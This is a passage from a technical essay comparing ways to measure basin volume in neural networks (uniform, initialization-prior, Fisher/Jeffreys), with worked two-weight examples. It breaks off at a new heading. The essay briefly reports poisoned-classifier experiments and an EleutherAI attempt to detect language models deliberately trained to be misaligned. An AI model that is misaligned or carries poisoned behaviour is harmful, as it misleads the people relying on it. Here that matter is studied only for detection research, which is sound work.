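Nobody runs training long enough for this to matter, but it means that the Langevin argument, taken to its limit, doesn't support ranking minima by the total Lebesgue volume around them. A defender of uniform volume has to restrict the measure to a neighbourhood that training explores. Some evidence suggests that training stays local. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* reports that, along low-loss paths between minima, changes in curvature push the optimizer back toward the flatter regions near the minima. It describes early training as dominated by the slope of the loss, with these forces becoming more important later.

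### The area of a star domain

Huang et al. and Fan et al. both measure the local volume of the star domain around a trained network. Fan et al. prefer this to the volume of the whole low-loss region because that region may be infinite, and networks within it can differ widely in how well they perform on new data. In the two-weight network, the star domain has a finite area with an exact formula.

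The weights whose slope lies within ε of 1 form a band between the curves w2 = (1 − ε)/w1 and w2 = (1 + ε)/w1. The star domain has its anchor at a point (b, 1/b), where the slope is 1.

1. The set of points above the lower curve is convex. A straight line from the anchor that crosses the lower curve can never come back into the band, so this curve hides nothing.
2. The set of points above the upper curve is also convex, but the anchor lies outside it. A line can enter this high-loss set and come out again into the band further along. That further part has low loss but does not belong to the star domain.
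3. Two lines from the anchor just touch the upper curve, at w1 = b(1 + ε)(1 ± √(ε/(1 + ε))). Between these two points, the star domain fills the whole width of the band. Beyond them, it narrows between the touching line and the lower curve, and ends where they meet.
4. Adding up the pieces gives the area, and b cancels:

area = 2√(2ε(1 + ε)) + 2ε·ln((1 + p)/(1 − p)) − (1 − ε)·ln((1 + q)/(1 − q))

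with p = √(ε/(1 + ε)) and q = √(2ε/(1 + ε)).

For ε = 0.2 the three terms are 1.386, 0.347 and −1.054, so the area is about 0.68. When the anchor is (1, 1), the star domain runs from w1 = 0.30 to w1 = 2.67. Moving the anchor to (10, 0.1) changes that range to 3.0 to 26.7 and makes the domain a tenth as tall.

The same formula applies to slope 3 after we divide both weights by √3. This turns the band from 2.8 to 3.2 into a band around slope 1 with ε = 1/15, and divides its area by 3. The formula gives 0.1326, so the original star domain has area 0.398. The area for slope 1 is therefore 1.7 times the area for slope 3, whereas the Langevin limit gave a ratio of 1.

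The difference comes from the rule about straight lines. Both bands have the same area over any given factor of w1, but the slope-1 star domain covers a factor of 8.9 in w1 and the slope-3 star domain only 3.5, because a straight line can follow the slope-1 valley for longer before it leaves the band. The ratio of the two star domains' areas barely changes as the tolerance shrinks, and approaches √3, or about 1.73. So uniform volume in the trained coordinates gives a single answer only once we specify how much of the valley to count.

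### Anchors along the valley

The area is the same at every anchor only because each layer of this network has one weight. With three inputs and one hidden unit, the first layer has three weights. Doubling them and halving the second layer's one weight multiplies the volume of the star domain by 4 without changing the function.

Gradient descent behaves differently at these equivalent networks, so a measure of what training finds can arguably differ between them too. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the weights diverge if η is larger than 2/λ. In the two-weight network the curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent can stay at the first point with any step size below 1, but it can stay at the second only with step sizes below about 0.02. This is a good reason to take position along the valley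 into account, but it is a weaker argument for using the star domain, which has area 0.68 at both points.

Star domains can also have infinite volume. Fan and colleagues mention that a network may ignore some input pixels, in which case the weights attached to those pixels can take any value. If one weight must stay between −1 and 1 and a second weight has no effect, the distance to the boundary in a direction at angle φ is 1/|cos φ|. This distance is finite in almost every direction, so a program that samples directions will report a finite number, even though the average of the squared distance is infinite. *Hessian and Basin volume* warns that the median estimate here rises without bound as the number of samples increases.

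### Measuring minima across data sizes

Fan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and rely on comparisons instead of absolute sizes. They mainly ask why a network trained on a small data set never turns out as good as one trained on a large data set. The good network also fits the small data set, but the volume hypothesis suggests that training misses it because its basin is small.

To test this, they trained networks on increasingly large subsets of several data sets, then measured all the resulting minima on the same loss landscape, defined by a given subset. For each minimum, they drew 500 random directions and found how far the weights could move in each before the loss exceeded 0.1. One measurement took 50,000 passes over the data. They repeated the experiments with different initial weights and different splits of the data.

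On MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, networks trained on 60 images classified 67.5% of new images correctly, while networks trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. On the loss landscape of the 60 images, the less accurate networks had larger volumes. The same pattern appeared in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, and on larger subsets, where the minimum found by training on a subset always had a larger volume than the minima found by training on more data. Adding data that a network had not seen soon raised its loss above the cutoff, and its volume fell to zero.

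This supports the idea that training favors large basins, at least among the candidates tested. But it contradicts the idea that large basins generalize well, because the best networks had the smallest basins.

The volume of the minimum that training finds also shrinks as the data set grows. Fan and colleagues fit this with a power law, in which the largest radius among the sampled directions is proportional to D^α, where D is the number of training examples. For their standard MNIST network α is −0.1835, so ten times as much data shortens the radius by about 34%. That network has about 235,000 weights, so its volume falls by some 43,000 orders of magnitude. They checked how α responds to changes in the method:

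| MNIST network | α | Reduction in radius for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (500 directions, loss cutoff 0.1) | −0.1835 | 34% |
| 50 directions | −0.1892 | 35% |
| Loss cutoff 0.01 | −0.2647 | 46% |
| 5,000 passes through the training data | −0.2116 | 39% |
| Trained with SGD instead of AdamW | −0.1447 | 28% |
| Steps not scaled by the size of the weights | −0.0863 | 18% |

The direction of the trend is the same throughout, but its size depends heavily on the method. The last two rows matter most to the case for uniform volume. The standard experiments depart from Euclidean distance by training with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and by scaling each random direction by the size of the weights. Removing either one separately did not change the ranking of the minima, although the unscaled volumes varied more between runs.

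The estimates also reflect volume less than they seem to, because the longest sampled radius dominates them. For the 60-image landscape, Fan and colleagues also compared the mean and shortest radii, and most of these comparisons gave the same ranking.

### Comparing minima trained on different data

A basin's volume depends on the training data because the data define the loss. If we measure each minimum on its own training set, networks trained on more data have smaller volumes and generalize better. If we hold the data set fixed and vary the training method, larger volumes usually go with better generalization. Fan and colleagues found that smaller batches, and an optimizer that looks for flat minima, led to larger volumes and higher test accuracy. There are exceptions even with fixed data. When they trained a network on arithmetic modulo 97 for 5,000 passes instead of 500, the training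 loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose dramatically and the volume shrank. Comparing the volumes of networks trained on different amounts of data therefore can't tell us which one will generalize better.

The finding that training reaches the largest basin also has exceptions. On the arithmetic task and on the swiss roll, a toy problem in which the classes form interleaved spirals, the minimum that training found was sometimes smaller than minima from larger data sets. Fan and colleagues suggest that there might be many such small minima with a large combined volume. They also note that the differences were no bigger than the variation between random seeds. The suggestion is reasonable, but a star domain around one trained network can't test it, because it doesn't show how many similar minima there are.

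Testing whether uniform volume explains what training finds requires the total volume of all the networks that fit the data. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated such totals for a small network on a spiral data set. Among networks with no training errors, those in the most voluminous group had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. Pakman and colleagues estimated the totals for their networks with weights of +1 and −1. With 30 MNIST training images, the most common kind of network with no training errors classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent on the same architecture. With 600 images, the accuracies were 75.0% and 88.5%. The 30-image result is consistent with Fan and colleagues' conclusion that the largest volumes generalize poorly when data are scarce. But gradient descent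 did far better than a typical draw from the uniform measure, so uniform volume alone does not explain what training found in these networks.

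## The case for weighting volume by the initialization distribution

Uniform volume needs a boundary that the loss does not provide, but every region has a finite size if we measure it by its prior mass under the initialization distribution. The software draws every weight from this distribution before training, and it is usually a Gaussian centred on zero or a uniform distribution on a small interval. In Scherlis and Belrose's account, the initialization also keeps the comparison between basins fair during training, and the optimizer only has to be fair within each basin.

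### Local volume

Scherlis and Belrose define local volume around a particular setting of the weights, called the anchor. Given a cost function and a cutoff, the anchor's neighbourhood is the largest star domain around it in which the cost stays below the cutoff. The local volume is the measure of this neighbourhood, under either a uniform or a Gaussian measure. If the whole space has measure one, the local volume is a probability.

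The cost can be the training loss, but Scherlis and Belrose prefer the KL divergence, which measures how far a nearby network's predictions are from the anchor's. It is zero at the anchor and can be computed without correct answers, so it works for partly trained networks. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose the network y = w1·w2·x predicts a Gaussian with variance one around y. The KL divergence between slope 1 and slope s is then ½·(s − 1)², so the band of slopes from 0.8 to 1.2 is the region within 0.02 nats of slope 1.

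Unused weights can make a region's Lebesgue volume infinite, but its Gaussian measure stays finite. Scherlis and Belrose ran into this problem when they tested a small network on handwritten digits, because several pixels in the images are never used. Under a prior that draws each weight independently, an unused weight multiplies the region's probability by one. In the earlier example, where one weight must stay between −1 and 1 and a second has no effect, the region has probability 0.68 under a standard Gaussian, and adding a thousand more unused weights doesn't change that.

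To compute the prior mass, Scherlis and Belrose sample directions from the anchor as before. Instead of raising each radius to the power n, they integrate the prior density ρ along the ray:

contribution of direction u = ∫₀^r(u) ρ(θ + t·u) · t^(n−1) dt

The factor t^(n−1) grows with distance, but a Gaussian density eventually falls faster, so the integral is finite even when r(u) is infinite.

The prior also distinguishes between weights that implement the same function. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) both have slope 1, and their star domains have the same area. Under a standard Gaussian on each weight, the density is proportional to exp(−½(w1² + w2²)), which makes (1, 1) about 35 times as dense as (3, 1/3). The prior masses of the two star domains are much closer:

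| Anchor | Area of star domain | Prior density at anchor | Prior mass of star domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.68 | 0.0585 | 0.026 |
| (3, 1/3) | 0.68 | 0.0017 | 0.0087 |

The masses differ by a factor of only 3 because the second star domain extends along the valley to about (0.90, 0.89), where the density is much higher than at its anchor. As the tolerance decreases, both star domains shrink toward their anchors and the ratio rises toward 35. The density at an anchor is therefore a poor guide to the mass of the region around it unless the region is small.

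### Estimates for trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability of the Pythia 31M basin under the initialization distribution at about one in 10 to the power 360 million. They used a KL divergence cutoff of 0.01 nats, measured on 20 text sequences containing 10,926 tokens. The estimate equals about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights, while storing the weights in ordinary single precision would take only 32 bits each. Either the estimated probability is much too low, or the trained weights lie where the initialization density is very small.

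The cutoff has a fairly small effect on the exponent of the estimated volume. For Pythia, the volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, as in the quadratic approximation, so reducing the cutoff tenfold would lower the estimate by about 15.5 million orders of magnitude, only 4% of the exponent.

The main evidence that prior mass tracks generalization comes from a poisoning experiment. Scherlis and Belrose trained ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with a poisoned loss like that of Huang and colleagues. With a cutoff of 0.01 nats on 1,024 held-out images, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume. Scherlis and Belrose also computed the volumes on the clean training images, where the two networks behave almost identically, and report that these volumes were enough to detect the poisoned network.

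The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison sets began to diverge sharply. Scherlis and Belrose explain that poisoning at first slows learning, which keeps the volume large, and that overfitting later shrinks it. This fits the idea that a network's volume falls as it learns more, but it also means that a large volume can indicate an undertrained network. The volume followed a similar trend across cutoffs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², but at 10⁻⁶ the poisoned network's volume plummeted, which they traced to rounding errors.

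These figures are lower bounds, by Markov's inequality. The volume estimator is never negative and is right on average, so the chance that it exceeds the true volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. Underestimates have no such limit, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. To prove that the poisoned region is smaller, we would need an upper bound on its volume, which the method does not give. The ranking was the same with and without the improved sampling of flat directions, which makes an artefact less likely. But without that sampling, a single outlying direction dominated the estimate for the normal network.

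The poisoning result also gives little reason to prefer the Gaussian measure to uniform volume, because both give the same ranking. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned minima were smaller using uniform volume. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan and colleagues extended the test to MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random steps scaled to the size of the weights. Poisoned minima were again smaller, apart from a few CIFAR-10 runs with little poisoning. They credit the Gaussian measure with avoiding infinite volumes, but continue to use local volumes without it.

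Later uses of local volume have been disappointing. EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose work, applied it to randomly initialized networks, hoping to extend earlier findings about the simplicity of the functions they compute. In a later post, EleutherAI described its earlier results on such biases as negative and reported two more tests:

- In the first, the researchers tried to tell language models that had been deliberately trained to be misaligned from aligned ones. The behaviour of the misaligned models changed slightly less under random changes to the weights, and local volume separated the two groups poorly.
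- The second looked for anomalous inputs. Treating inputs with small local volumes as anomalous gave an average score of 0.380, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method based on the network's internal activations scored 0.762.

The two tests weaken the case for reading a small local volume as a sign of complex behaviour. They do not contradict the poisoning result, because neither measures generalization. EleutherAI has no plans to continue this line of research.

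### Prior mass as a description length

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber read a large volume as a short description of the weights. The bits-back argument makes this correspondence exact for any prior. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the argument to Wallace in 1990 and then to Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993).

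Suppose a sender wants to transmit the correct answers for a set of training examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender trains a network, finds a region A of weights that all work about equally well, and sends one of them.

1. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a prior density ρ, and divide weight space into tiny cells of volume t.
2. The sender picks a cell in A at random. If A has Lebesgue volume V, it contains V/t cells, so the choice uses up log₂(V/t) random bits.
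3. The sender transmits the chosen weights θ in a code based on the prior, which takes −log₂(ρ(θ)·t) bits, and then the corrections that turn the network's predictions into the correct answers.
4. The receiver reconstructs the answers, reruns the sender's training algorithm and recovers A. Knowing which cell the sender picked, the receiver can work out the random bits behind the choice. These bits could have carried another message, so they count as a refund.

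The cost of the weights is the price in step 3 minus the refund. The cell size t cancels, and the average over A is

cost of the weights = average over A of log₂( (1/V) / ρ(θ) ) = KL(uniform on A, prior)

The total description length also includes the length of the corrections, −Σ log₂ p(data), averaged over A. Scherlis and Belrose omit the minus sign, so in their printed formula a worse fit would shorten the description.

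For any distribution Q inside A, the number of bits needed to send the weights is −log₂(prior mass of A) plus the KL divergence between Q and the prior restricted to A. The KL divergence is zero only if Q is that restricted prior, so a uniform Q needs at least as many bits and can need many more. For the star domain around (1, 1), the uniform Q needs 5.5 bits and the restricted prior 5.3. For the one around (3, 1/3), they need 13.5 and 6.9 bits, because the uniform Q often picks weights far out in the valley, which take many bits to send. When unused weights make the volume infinite, there is no uniform distribution on A, but the restricted prior still exists. The prior mass is therefore the better definition, and the KL formula with a uniform distribution gives an upper bound on −log₂(prior mass of A).

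For a Gaussian prior with covariance Σ, the formula for the uniform choice splits into parts that are easy to interpret. In nats,

KL = (n/2)·log 2π + ½·log det Σ + ½·(average over A of θᵀΣ⁻¹θ) − log V

The first two terms are the same for every region. The third is half the mean squared distance from the origin, measured in standard deviations of the prior, and the last is the Lebesgue volume. A region therefore has a short description if it is large and close to the origin.

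A change in either term can offset a change in the other. Suppose a network's squared distance from the origin is n, as it is for a typical initial draw in these units. Making every weight 10% larger raises the third term by ½·0.21·n, or 0.105·n nats. Making the region 10% narrower in every direction raises the last term by the same amount, because log 0.9 is −0.105. For the ConvNeXt classifier, either change would reduce the region's size by about 155,000 orders of magnitude.

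Hinton and van Camp show that weight decay follows from a cruder version of the same scheme. If the sender codes every weight to the same fine precision with a fixed Gaussian, the number of bits needed grows linearly with the sum of the squared weights. This penalty depends on distance from the origin but not on how precisely each weight needs to be sent. The bits-back argument accounts for that precision by including the width of the region.

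The logarithm of a probability also appears in learning theory. Pakman and colleagues apply it to Guess and Check, which needs 1/p draws on average if each draw succeeds with probability p. It therefore behaves like a learner choosing among about 1/p candidates. By standard results, the number of examples needed to generalize grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, here −log p, regardless of how many weights the network has. But p is the probability of all the weights that fit the data, while a local volume covers only those visible from one anchor.

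### Carrying the prior into new coordinates

The prior mass of a region does not depend on the coordinates, provided the prior is transformed with them. The same is true of the KL divergence, which averages log(q/p) for two densities q and p. A one-to-one change of coordinates divides both densities by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, so their ratio does not change. The standard Gaussian is still not invariant under scale symmetry, since it assigns different densities to (1, 1) and (3, 1/3).

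The condition is easy to break by writing "standard Gaussian" again in the new weights. In the one-weight network, let the prior be a standard Gaussian restricted to positive values. If we store u = w² or v = ln w and declare a fresh standard Gaussian on the stored number (again restricted to positive values for u), we get other answers than if we had carried the prior along:

| Prior | Slopes 0.8 to 1.2 | Slopes 2.8 to 3.2 | First divided by second |
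|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian in w, in any coordinates | 0.194 | 0.0037 | 52 |
| Gaussian declared again in u = w² | 0.372 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Gaussian declared again in v = ln w | 0.161 | 0.029 | 5.5 |

The second set of slopes takes 8 bits to specify under the original prior and 48 bits under the Gaussian defined in u, because the two priors differ even though the networks are the same.

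A second mistake is to compare densities at single points. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that a probability density can peak at different places in different coordinates, even when it is transformed correctly. Here the density in w is highest as w approaches zero. In v, the same distribution has a density proportional to w·exp(−½w²), which is highest at w = 1. The "most probable" slope therefore depends on the coordinates, but the probability of any interval of slopes does not. In the bits-back argument, the uniform distribution on A and the star domain must also be transformed when the coordinates change.

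Kristiadi and colleagues apply the rule to two common ways of setting up wide networks. In the standard parameterization, the weights that follow a layer of h units have an initial variance of σ²/h. In the neural-tangent parameterization, which is popular in theories of very wide networks, they have an initial variance of one, and the network multiplies them by σ/√h before using them. The map ψ = (σ/√h)·θ does not make the two setups reparameterizations of each other if θ and ψ both have a Gaussian prior of variance σ²/h, because the map changes the variance. With σ = 1 and h = 4, for example, θ has variance 1/4, so ψ = θ/2 should have variance 1/16. Giving ψ a variance of 1/4 is equivalent to giving θ a variance of one, which makes its Gaussian twice as wide as the original. Kristiadi and colleagues give the transformed prior on ψ a variance of one, which would follow from the inverse map.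 This slip does not affect their conclusion that the two setups are different models with different priors.

We can also match the two setups by their effective weights, the numbers that multiply the layer's inputs. These have variance σ²/h in both setups, so any region of effective weights has the same prior mass. Training still differs, because a gradient step on the stored weights with the same learning rate moves the effective weights only σ²/h times as far in the neural-tangent version. Prior mass therefore cannot explain differences in training between the setups.

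### Which Gaussian?

Critics can object that the scale of the prior is a choice that strongly affects the result. If each weight has standard deviation 1, the density at (1, 1) is 35 times the density at (3, 1/3). The ratio is 2.4 with standard deviation 2 and 1.5 million with standard deviation 0.5. Using different scales for the two layers can even reverse the ranking. If w1 has standard deviation 3 and w2 has 1/3, the density at (3, 1/3) is 35 times the density at (1, 1).

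The usual argument for weighting by the initialization distribution is that the software fixed the scale when it drew the initial weights, so the analyst does not choose it. This is persuasive for a trained network, but two people who initialize the same architecture differently will measure the same region differently. Hinton and van Camp instead fitted the prior's mean and variance to the data, since a badly chosen prior increases the number of bits needed to send the weights. They also saw reason to use separate priors for weights into and out of the hidden units, which may need different scales. They admitted that a fitted prior was a "funny kind of prior" and ignored the few bits needed to send its parameters. Fitting the prior shortens the description, but the result is no longer the distribution that generated the initial weights. Two trained networks would also get different priors,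 so comparing their regions would require choosing one. Networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, like those of Pakman and colleagues, avoid the problem because they have no scale to set.

Another objection is that trained weights may lie far from where the initialization distribution puts most of its mass. In high dimensions, the length of a Gaussian draw hardly varies. For a network with 3.4 million weights, the chance that an initial draw is at least 10% longer than typical is about one in 10^14,000. If training lengthens the weights by that much, they end up outside the region that contains nearly all of the initialization's mass. With a uniform initialization between −1 and 1, the density at (3, 1/3) is zero.

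A defender can fairly answer that a prior is meant to weigh solutions before the data arrive, and that nobody expects a random draw to land on a trained network. But a small prior mass can then reflect large weights as well as a narrow region. The poisoned ConvNeXt network could have had the smaller local volume only because its weights were larger. Reporting the distance and volume terms separately would show whether this was the reason. Scherlis and Belrose also suggest measuring the initial weights from which training reaches a given behaviour, instead of the region where it ends. Those starting points lie where the initialization puts its mass, so the objection would not apply, but one would need to know how training maps starting points to results.

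Weight decay gives a third reason to doubt the initialization measure, since a squared penalty on the weights acts like a Gaussian prior that can differ from the initialization distribution. Suppose the training objective is the average loss over N examples plus (λ/2)·‖θ‖². Multiplying it by N gives the negative logarithm of a Bayesian posterior whose prior has variance 1/(N·λ) for each weight. With 50,000 examples and λ = 0.0005, the prior's standard deviation is 0.2. In the standard parameterization with σ = 1, weights that follow a layer of 1,000 units start with a standard deviation of 0.032, about a sixth as large.

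The initialization distribution is easier to justify as the measure early in training, and the prior implied by weight decay is easier to justify once noisy training has run long enough that its result no longer depends on where it started. Real runs fall somewhere in between. The weight-decay prior is wider, so its log density falls 40 times more slowly with squared distance from the origin. A network with large weights in a wide region could therefore rank below a network with small weights in a narrow region under the initialization prior, but above it under the weight-decay prior.

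## The case for Fisher or Jeffreys volume

Uniform volume depends on the analyst's choice of coordinates, and prior mass depends on how the software draws the initial weights. Fisher volume instead depends on the network's predictions. It treats two weight settings as close if their predictions are hard to tell apart, whichever coordinates we use for the weights.

### The Fisher matrix and its volume

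The method needs a model that predicts probabilities p(y | x, θ). A classifier already does, and for a network that outputs a number we can again assume a Gaussian of variance one around the output. The Fisher information matrix is

F(θ) = average of (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ

where ∇log p contains the derivatives of the log probability with respect to the weights. The average runs over inputs x and over answers y drawn from the model's own predictions, so it needs no correct labels. The matrix also measures how far predictions move after a small step δ, because the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½·δᵀFδ.

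In the one-weight network y = w·x, the derivative of log p is (y − w·x)·x. Its average square is the variance of x, which is one, so F = 1 at every slope. A step of 0.2 therefore produces a KL divergence of 0.02 nats wherever it starts.

The Jeffreys volume of a region A, which takes its name from the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, is

Jeffreys volume of A = ∫_A √det F(θ) dθ

Jeffreys volume is the same in all coordinates. If the whole space has finite Jeffreys volume, dividing by that total gives a probability distribution, the Jeffreys prior.

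1. By the chain rule, the gradient of log p in η is (∇g)ᵀ times its gradient in θ.
2. The Fisher matrix in the new coordinates is therefore F_η = (∇g)ᵀ F (∇g).
3. Taking determinants gives √det F_η = √det F · |det ∇g|.
4. Since dθ = |det ∇g| dη, it follows that √det F_η dη = √det F dθ.

Any metric gives invariant volumes if we transform it along with the coordinates, but we can compute the Fisher matrix from its definition in the new coordinates without knowing the old ones. For example, if F = 1 in the coordinate w, computing F directly in u = w² gives 1/(4u), the same value as transforming it.

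The same proof covers symmetries. If a map sends every weight setting to one with the same predictions, a region and its image have the same Jeffreys volume. This appears to solve the problem that rescaling layers causes for Lebesgue volume.

### Counting distinguishable distributions

*Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on The Space of Probability Distributions* (Balasubramanian, 1997) interprets Jeffreys volume as a count of the distributions that data can distinguish.

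1. Draw N observations from one of two settings, θp or θq, and ask someone to guess which one produced them. Let β be the smallest achievable chance of mistaking θq for θp, given that the opposite mistake has a chance of at most ε.
2. By a standard result called Stein's lemma, β falls roughly as exp(−N·KL) for large N, where KL is the divergence between the two distributions.
3. All settings whose divergence from θp is at most κ/N are therefore hard to distinguish from θp. The constant κ depends on the error rates we tolerate.
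4. For large N, these settings form an ellipsoid around θp, whose volume follows from the quadratic approximation. It is ω_d·(2κ/N)^(d/2)/√det F, where d is the number of weights.
5. Cover the space with such ellipsoids and give each one the same weight. The density at a point is then proportional to √det F, and κ and N cancel.

The equal weights in step 5 are an assumption, which Balasubramanian calls translation invariance. If we accept it, the Jeffreys prior is uniform over distributions instead of over parameters.

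With 1,000 observations and κ = 0.64 (error rates β = 0.5 and ε = 0.05), each interval of indistinguishable slopes in the one-weight network is 0.072 long. About 5.6 of these intervals fit between slopes 0.8 and 1.2, and as many fit between 2.8 and 3.2. In the coordinate u = w², the intervals are 0.14 long near slope 1 and 0.43 long near slope 3. The range from 2.8 to 3.2 is therefore three times as long in u as the range from 0.8 to 1.2, but each range still contains about 5.6 intervals.

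Jeffreys volume can also be finite where Lebesgue volume is infinite. Dowty (2014), in *Volumes of logistic regression models with applications to model selection*, studies logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of inputs. With one weight and one observation whose input is not zero, the weight can be any real number, but the Jeffreys volume of that infinite line is π, because very large weights of the same sign all give nearly the same prediction. Dowty proves that a model with q weights and n observations has a Jeffreys volume between π^q and (n choose q)·π^q, provided that no input is redundant.

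The total Jeffreys volume can be infinite. In the one-weight network with Gaussian predictions, a given change in slope is as distinguishable at large slopes as at small ones, so the Jeffreys prior cannot be normalized unless the slope is bounded. Balasubramanian assumes a bounded parameter space.

### Jeffreys volume in a description length

Balasubramanian wanted to choose between families of models, such as a single Gaussian and a mixture of fifty exponentials. For a family with d parameters and N observations, he averages the probability of the data over the Jeffreys prior. The negative logarithm of this average is approximately

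−log p(data | θ̂) + (d/2)·log(N/2π) + log ∫√det F dθ + ½·log(det H / det F)

where θ̂ is the best-fitting setting, H is the Hessian of the average log loss there, and the matrices in the last term are both evaluated at θ̂. Lower values are better.

- The first term measures how badly the best member of the family fits the data.
- The second charges for each parameter, and the charge grows slowly with the amount of data.
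- The third is the logarithm of the family's total Jeffreys volume.
- The fourth compares the curvature of the loss with the Fisher matrix. Balasubramanian reads it as a measure of robustness, because it is low when many distinguishable members of the family fit nearly as well as the best one.

Jorma Rissanen, who developed the principle of minimum description length, had already proposed the first two terms as the "stochastic complexity" of a family, and later added the third. Balasubramanian argues that stochastic complexity cuts off a longer expansion too early, and that including the remaining terms would give shorter codes when data are limited. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt (2000), in *Counting probability distributions*, likewise define a model's complexity through the geometry of the distributions it contains.

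The second and third terms add up to the logarithm of the number of distributions the data can distinguish. If we restrict the slope in the one-weight network to values between 0 and 10 and collect 1,000 observations, the two terms are 2.5 and 2.3 nats. Their sum is 4.8 nats, the logarithm of about 126, so the data can distinguish about 126 slopes and the sender needs 4.8 nats to identify one of them.

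### What happens when weights are redundant

The derivation requires a Fisher matrix with a positive determinant. In the two-weight network y = w1·w2·x, the derivatives of the output with respect to the two weights are w2·x and w1·x, so

F = [ w2², w1·w2 ; w1·w2, w1² ]

and det F = w1²·w2² − (w1·w2)² = 0. Every region of weight space therefore has Jeffreys volume zero, including the slope-1 and slope-3 bands. The invariance under symmetry still holds, but here it only guarantees that zero equals zero. A continuous symmetry always creates a direction in which the predictions don't change, and one such direction is enough to make the determinant zero.

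Our image classifier has at least one such direction for each of its 100 hidden ReLU units, so its Fisher matrix is singular everywhere, however many images we use. Computing the matrix on a limited number of images adds more of these directions. *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (Sun and Nielsen, 2023) shows that for a classifier with m classes, the matrix computed on N inputs has rank at most (m − 1)·N. For ConvNeXt Atto on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this limit is 450,000, so at least 87% of the directions in its weight space have no Fisher information.

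The description-length formula fails badly for a network this large. With 3.4 million parameters, its second term alone is about 15 million nats, while sending the 50,000 labels without any network takes about 115,000 nats. Replacing the number of parameters with 450,000 still gives about 2 million nats.

One solution is to remove the redundant directions. If the slope is the only coordinate, the Fisher information is one, and both bands have Jeffreys volume 0.4, a ratio of 1. This ignores how many weight settings implement each slope, and it requires coordinates that separate the redundant directions from the others. Such coordinates may not exist in a deep network. Sun and Nielsen point out that the rank of the Fisher matrix can vary from point to point, and that the directions are sure to be separable only at a single point. Even in the two-weight network, the rank is one everywhere except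 at the origin, where it is zero.

Other repairs keep all the weights. Optimizers that need the inverse of a singular Fisher matrix often use a pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the rest. The corresponding volume multiplies together only the nonzero eigenvalues. Damping instead adds a small constant ε₁ to every eigenvalue, so the determinant is always positive. Sun and Nielsen (2021), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, propose this for volumes and acknowledge that the result varies with the coordinates. The table applies both repairs to the positive pieces of the two bands, cut off at w1 = 1 and w1 = 10:

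| Method | Volume, slopes 0.8 to 1.2 | Volume, slopes 2.8 to 3.2 | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Slope as the only coordinate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Nonzero eigenvalues, in w1 and w2 | 3.66 | 4.00 | 1.09 |
| Nonzero eigenvalues, in ln w1 and ln w2 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1 |
| Damping with ε₁ = 0.01, in w1 and w2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| Damping with ε₁ = 0.01, in ln w1 and ln w2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 |

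The ratios differ only slightly here, but both repairs lose invariance. They also make the volume of the infinite valley grow faster, because the nonzero eigenvalue, w1² + w2², increases along the valley. Extending the cutoff from w1 = 10 to w1 = 100 multiplies the volume of the slope-1 band by about 11, while its Lebesgue area only doubles.

Damping causes a more serious problem when two regions have different ranks, because the choice of ε₁ can then determine which region has the larger volume. Each redundant direction contributes a factor of about √ε₁ to the volume. If one region has 1,000 more redundant directions than another, dividing ε₁ by 100 divides the ratio of its volume to the other's by 10^1000.

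To keep the total finite, Sun and Nielsen's 2021 paper multiplies the damped volume by a Gaussian:

p(θ) = (1/V) · exp(−‖θ‖²/(2ε₂²)) · √det(F + ε₁·I)

Here I is the identity matrix, ε₂ sets the width of the Gaussian and V makes the total probability one. When ε₁ is large, the determinant is nearly constant and p is an ordinary Gaussian prior. When ε₁ goes to zero and ε₂ to infinity, p approaches the Jeffreys prior, if one exists. In the two-weight network with ε₂ = 1, the slope-1 band is about 12 times as likely as the slope-3 band if ε₁ is very large, and 7.7 times as likely if ε₁ is close to zero. Raising ε₂ to 10 with ε₁ close to zero lowers the ratio to 1.06. This prior can give any ratio between 1 and 12, depending on two constants that the data do not determine. The prior also depends on the coordinates, which Sun and Nielsen fix as the stored weights, up to a rotation.

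The same paper argues that redundant directions contribute "negative complexity" because the observed data do not constrain them. One of its approximations for a network's description length contains a negative term that grows in proportion to the number of weights and, for very wide networks, to the square of the number of observations. A large enough network would then have a negative description length, which is impossible for data such as class labels. The 2023 paper proves that the complexity term is never negative. If the prior is a Gaussian of variance σ² centred on the solution, a direction with curvature λ adds ½·log(1 + N·λ·σ²) nats. This is zero for a flat direction, so redundant weights neither increase nor reduce the complexity under this prior.

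The 2023 paper objects to the Gaussian prior because that prior changes under a change of coordinates and counts equivalent networks more than once. For the Jeffreys prior, the paper assumes that the weight space splits cleanly into a regular part and a redundant part, and it acknowledges that the result is hard to compute.

### Why flatness drops out

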